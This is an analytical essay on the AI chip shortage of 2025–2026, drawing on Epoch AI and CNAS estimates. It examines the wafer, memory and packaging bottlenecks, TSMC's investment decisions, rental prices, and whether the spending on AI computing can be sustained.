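An AI chip has three main inputs. The logic die is the piece of silicon that does the calculations. TSMC makes many dies at once on a thin disc called a wafer, then cuts the wafer up. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips that feeds data to the logic die quickly, and nearly all of it comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Advanced packaging joins the die and the memory on one base. Almost every major AI chip uses TSMC's version, CoWoS.

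The factories in turn need specialised tools. The most complex is a machine that prints circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes it. After packaging, a chip still needs circuit boards, optical links to other chips, a building and about 1,000 watts of electricity.

An AI chip can't do without any of these, and a surplus of one doesn't make up for a lack of another. If W, P and M are the supplies of wafers, packaging and memory, and w, p and m are the amounts that each chip uses, then

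number of chips = min(W/w, P/p, M/m).

If there were enough wafers for 20 million chips, enough packaging for 10 million and enough memory for 8 million, manufacturers could make only 8 million chips. Doubling the wafer supply would add none. Increasing the memory supply by half would add only 2 million, because packaging would then be the limit.

Engineers can somewhat change the proportions of dies, memory and packaging needed to make AI chips, by designing chips with less memory or reducing the number that fail in production. A packaging fault usually wastes the die and the memory too. But designs take years to change, so over a year or two the scarcest input limits how many chips can be made.

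### Which input was scarce in 2025

Epoch AI estimated that the four largest designers of AI chips, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, used over 90% of the world's supply of advanced packaging and of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2025, measured by value, but only about 12% of its advanced logic. A more detailed version of the estimate gives 87% for packaging, 90% for HBM and 10% for logic.

The researchers worked backwards from chip sales, multiplying the number of chips of each type by the packaging, memory and silicon in each one. They then adjusted for failures, unsold stock and the weeks between manufacture and sale. For logic, they calculated the number of wafers by dividing TSMC's revenue from its two most advanced types by an estimated price. In the last quarter of 2025, $8 billion of revenue from one type at $20,000 a wafer implies 400,000 wafers.

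These shares suggest that packaging and memory limited production. A buyer that uses 12% of the advanced wafers can triple its share by outbidding makers of phones and laptops, but buyers that already use 90% of the packaging can get at most 11% more until somebody builds more capacity.

However, a large share does not prove that an input is scarce. Hardly anyone except AI chip designers needs HBM or CoWoS, so the designers' share would be high even in a glut. Epoch AI compared packaging use with estimated capacity, so a figure near 100% is good evidence of a shortage. For HBM, it compared use with total sales, which don't include unused capacity. The evidence that memory was scarce comes mainly from rising prices and sold-out manufacturers.

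The quarterly estimates show the pressure moving from packaging to memory:

| Quarter | Share of packaging | Share of HBM |
|---|---|---|
| October to December 2024 | 98% | 64% |
| January to March 2025 | 99% | 85% |
| October to December 2025 | 84% | 97% |

Packaging supply became less tight because TSMC nearly doubled its capacity in 2025. Memory supply became tighter because newer chips need much more memory. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes, compared with 80 for the H100. Some of the rise in the HBM share occurred because Chinese companies stockpiled memory in late 2024 and bought far less after US export controls took effect. Epoch AI warns that the quarterly figures are much less certain than the annual ones.

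### How the bottleneck moved

The most useful history of the shortage is CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), published in May by the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank. It argues for keeping AI chips away from China, an argument that is stronger if chips are scarce. But it relies largely on dated statements by companies, which later statements extend to December:

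| Date | What people named as the main limit |
|---|---|
| 2023 | Packaging (CNAS) |
| 2024 and 2025 | Power for data centres, in most cases (CNAS) |
| Late 2025 | HBM, perhaps (Epoch AI) |
| January 2026 | Wafers (TSMC) |
| March 2026 | TSMC's capacity (Broadcom); memory (OpenAI) |
| July 2026 | Packaging (TSMC) |
| December 2026 | Wafers, packaging, optical parts and circuit boards (Broadcom) |

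CNAS and Epoch AI disagree less about 2024 than they seem to, because Epoch AI asked what limited chip production, while CNAS asked what limited companies' plans to use chips. The two limits also affect each other. CNAS points out that a company that expects to run out of power orders fewer chips, which gives chipmakers less reason to expand. The power shortage of 2024 and 2025 may therefore have contributed to the chip shortage of 2026.

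In January 2026 TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that the bottleneck was his company's wafers, not electricity. AI chips had used only about 12% of advanced logic the year before, but that figure combines two generations of manufacturing, 5-nanometre and 3-nanometre. Nvidia's and Google's newest chips need the 3-nanometre process, which also makes processors for phones, and other customers had reserved much of the rest of its capacity. According to CNAS, TSMC was using about 70% of its 3-nanometre capacity in early 2025 and close to 100% or more by the end of the year, partly by delaying maintenance.

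In March, Broadcom, which helps Google design and produce its AI chips, said TSMC was reaching the limits of its capacity. On the same day, an OpenAI executive said the bottleneck was memory. Both could be right, because companies have different supply contracts and inventories.

At TSMC's annual meeting in June, Wei said that customers wanted more than the company could supply (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). A month later, he said that packaging was in such short supply that it was limiting his customers' growth, and he welcomed a rival packaging technology, which few companies with spare capacity would do (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026).

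Packaging probably became scarce again because capacity was growing at a slower rate. TSMC's packaging capacity rose from 14,500 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 37,500 a year later (up 159%) and 70,000 at the end of 2025 (up 87%). It is forecast to reach 100,000 at the end of 2026 (up 43%). These figures are midpoints of the ranges that Epoch AI collected.

When TSMC reported its next results in October, it told investors that it saw no sign of weaker demand and expected supply to be even tighter in 2027 than in 2026, according to 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]*, a report on a Korean news site. In April, Wei had still expected supply to catch up with demand in 2027. The company also described the supply of chipmaking tools as tight, though in July it had foreseen no bottleneck in its expansion plans.

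On December 4, EconoTimes' *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity* (2026) reported that Broadcom was short of optical components and circuit boards as well as wafers. Wafers and packaging are likely to remain in short supply through 2028.

When the bottleneck moves this often, several inputs are probably close to their limits at once. If so, expanding any one of them adds little, as in the invented example, and the shortage ends only when manufacturers have expanded them all.

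### Prices, rationing and short-term contracts

Rental prices are better evidence than executives' statements because customers pay them. CNAS found that an H100 cost more to rent in spring 2026 than it had several years earlier. An old chip's rent should normally fall as better chips arrive, halving in about two and a half years at the usual rate of improvement in computing per dollar. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the price of GPU time rose about 30% between the start of the year and May.

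The rise in chip rents is also evidence against power as the main limit in early 2026, but only when combined with other evidence, because a power shortage would raise the rent of chips that are already plugged in too. A power shortage would also leave companies with little use for more chips, so Nvidia and Broadcom would have had little reason to ask TSMC for extra capacity. They reportedly did ask, and TSMC turned them down.

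AI companies have responded to the shortage by rationing. In March Anthropic tightened the limits on customers' use of Claude at busy times. Meta decided to keep some of its older data centres running longer because it could not buy new servers fast enough.

The shortage has spread to other industries through memory. A gigabyte of HBM takes up three to four times as much wafer space as a gigabyte of the ordinary memory in phones and laptops, so switching a factory line to HBM removes far more ordinary memory than it adds for AI. According to CNAS, prices for some kinds of ordinary memory rose by more than 600% in 2025.

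The market researcher IDC estimates that supply agreements and fixed AI orders now take about half of the available memory capacity, Android Authority reported in December 2026. IDC expects the average smartphone price to rise by about 29% in 2026, and sales of phones and PCs to fall by about 14% each. In May, CNAS cited forecasts of smaller falls, 13% for phones and 11% for PCs. AI companies have therefore grown partly by outbidding people who would have bought cheap phones for the available memory.

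The shortage has cost Anthropic money. Fortune reported in November that the company had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit in the second, mainly because of expensive short-term contracts for computing. A company pays extra for such contracts when it needs capacity sooner than its long-term suppliers can provide it. Anthropic may be partly to blame for not ordering enough earlier, but few people then expected its revenue to grow so fast.

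In the same filing, Anthropic reported that its quarterly revenue had grown by 47%, down from 144% in the previous quarter. The slowdown could reflect either weakening demand or a shortage of chips. Growth of 47% a quarter is still 4.7-fold a year, faster than the world's supply of AI compute has grown, so a company with too few chips could hardly have grown much faster.

### Why chipmakers built too little

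CNAS argues that the shortage of 2026 is largely a result of earlier doubts about demand. The pandemic had made chipmakers wary. Carmakers cancelled orders in 2020, then could not get chips when sales recovered, and customers everywhere began to order more than they needed. Chipmakers expanded to meet those orders and ended up with costly spare capacity. Memory makers have been through several such cycles, and three companies now dominate a market that had more than 20 significant producers in the 1990s.

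After ChatGPT set off the AI boom, TSMC and the large memory companies invested less in 2023 and 2024 than they had in 2022, according to CNAS. TSMC's own figures imply that it invested about $30 billion in each of those two years, down from an average of $33 billion in 2021 and 2022. A new factory takes two to four years to build, so the low spending in 2023 and 2024 limits what TSMC can make now.

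When an analyst asked Wei in January whether AI demand was real, he said he was "very nervous about it" because TSMC was about to invest more than $50 billion and a mistake would be a disaster. He had spent months questioning the cloud companies that ultimately buy the chips. They showed him evidence that AI was helping their business, and he checked their finances and found that they were very rich.

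A sensible supplier may build too little capacity. Suppose a new factory will earn $10 billion if demand lasts and lose $20 billion if it doesn't, and its owner thinks there is a 60% chance that demand will last. The expected result is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20, a loss of $2 billion, so the owner doesn't build, and if demand does last, there is a shortage. The factory is worth building only if the owner thinks the chance of lasting demand is at least two-thirds. If customers pay enough in advance to cover half of the possible loss, the expected result becomes a profit of $2 billion.

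The supplier in this example ignores what a shortage costs its customers. TSMC can easily ignore that cost because its customers can't get the most advanced chips made elsewhere. Wei says switching to another manufacturer takes about five years. But a JPMorgan analyst suggested in July that a long shortage is also bad for TSMC, presumably because it encourages customers to help its rivals.

Caution is only part of the explanation, because even a bold manufacturer would have struggled to keep up with demand that rises several-fold a year. TSMC says its total capacity has historically grown by roughly 5% to 9% a year, and most of the extra wafers for AI have come from new or converted lines within that total. TSMC also underestimated demand after it had stopped doubting it. It raised its forecast for 2026 sales growth from close to 30% in January to slightly above 40% in July and 44% in October,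 according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). CNAS's argument is strongest for wafers and memory, where new factories would be open by now if companies had ordered them in 2023.

TSMC has since become much less cautious. It spent $40.9 billion in 2025 and plans to spend $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese account of the October results, reports that the company has nearly 25 building projects under way and that analysts, on average, expect it to spend about $75 billion in 2027.

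### Room to outbid other buyers

A shortage limits the whole industry, but a single company can still grow quickly by getting chips that others would have used. Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI developers have plenty of room to do this. At the end of 2025, the world's working AI chips had the computing power of about 12 million to 16 million H100s, depending on how long companies take to install the chips they buy. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, Anthropic probably more than 1 million, and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. Together, the three companies had 20% to 30% of the total.

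Google and Meta own about a third of the world's AI compute, but their frontier laboratories probably use only about half of that. The companies use the rest to recommend videos and posts, choose advertisements and serve Google's cloud customers. All five developers together therefore use less than half of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI calls these estimates tentative, especially for Google and Meta, which don't publish how they divide their chips among these uses.

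Money matters more to a leading developer's access to chips than talk of a shortage suggests. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year, more than it spent on all its computing in 2025, to rent chips that its competitor xAI was already using. The deal covered the whole of xAI's first Colossus data centre, which had the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, and part of the second.

However, many chips are not for sale, either because their owners earn good money with them or because they are under long contracts. CNAS notes that extra manufacturing capacity for wafers and memory is often unavailable at any price because customers have booked it years ahead.

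University researchers are limited by their budgets, even though the market as a whole is limited by supply. They were short of money for computing before the chip shortage began, and higher rental prices for chips make this worse. CNAS calculates that for every dollar the US government gave its programme of computing for researchers in 2026, large technology companies planned to invest about $23,000.

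The leading developers will also run out of other buyers to outbid. If OpenAI and Anthropic have 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple theirs each year while the world's total triples, their share will rise to 47% after three years and to more than 80% after five.

### Whether the money will last

The best argument that demand will become the limit is the amount of money involved. Investment in AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world GDP. The largest cloud companies have been increasing their investment by about 70% a year. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June that the combined investment of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash their businesses generate in the third quarter of 2026. They would then have to borrow, use their savings or raise money from shareholders.

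This weakens the reassurance Wei got in January. He concluded that his customers could afford their orders because they were very rich, but they had become rich mainly from advertising, online shopping, software and cloud services. As AI spending absorbs the cash from those businesses, the customers' orders depend more on whether AI itself makes money.

According to Fortune, Anthropic has promised to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. This is about 13 times its annual revenue at the third quarter's rate. The commitment is even harder to judge than the others because the company can meet it only if it keeps growing quickly for several years.

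Shares in Asian chipmakers fell sharply in October as investors worried about rising interest rates, the returns on AI investment and calls to slow AI development. TSMC replied that it takes into account its customers' finances, their progress in building data centres and the supply of power, and that demand still exceeds supply. It had sent teams to the United States to look at the power supply and the construction sites. DIGITIMES's *台積電喊話穩住AI供應鏈信心 先進半導體製程產能持續供不應求* (2026) reports that in late November Hou Yung-ching, a senior TSMC executive, repeated that short-term swings in the market had not changed the trend.

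TSMC's checks are good evidence that its customers want the chips and can pay for them now, but they don't establish that the customers will earn the money back. Wei said in January that he did not know whether the boom would last for three to five years. A shortage and a bubble can exist at the same time, because demand for chips depends on what buyers expect to earn.

Opposition to data centres is also growing. In November 2026 US voters sided against them in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures, by CNBC's count, and opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution. This opposition further limits the supply of computing power to AI developers, but chipmakers would see it as weak demand, because a customer without a site cancels its order. So far builders seem to have found other sites, and nothing in TSMC's order book suggests that local votes have had much effect.

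### The next two years and the next ten

For the next two years, supply is more likely than demand to be the limit. The factories that will produce chips in 2027 and 2028 are already open or under construction, and more money can't speed them up much. TSMC's second factory in Arizona should start production in the third quarter of 2027, and another 3-nanometre factory in Taiwan should follow in the first half of 2028. TSMC also expects to double its output of 2-nanometre wafers, its newest type, in 2027.

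Nobody knows whether this will be enough to reduce the shortage. Wei said in October that the gap was still large and that he could not tell whether it would widen or narrow, because customers kept asking for more (郑, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*). The head of SK Hynix has said the memory shortage could last until 2030. But supply can still jump when a new design reaches full production. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the Google chips Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

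A financial crisis could end the shortage much sooner. A few companies place most of the orders, so if some of them lost access to credit, chips could go from scarce to plentiful from one year to the next. The delay in opening new factories, which caused the shortage, would then cause a glut because the factories would still open after demand had fallen.

Over ten years, money is the more likely limit, because manufacturers have time to build factories, develop new processes and order more tools if customers commit to buying the output. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading developers can no longer grow by outbidding others, fourfold annual growth would require the whole industry to more than double its spending each year. Even if spending only doubled each year from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030, around 7% of current annual world output, and $32 trillion in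 2032.

Investors could afford this only if AI made the whole economy grow much faster. Otherwise, growth in compute will slow, as Nesov also expects, no matter how many factories TSMC can build.
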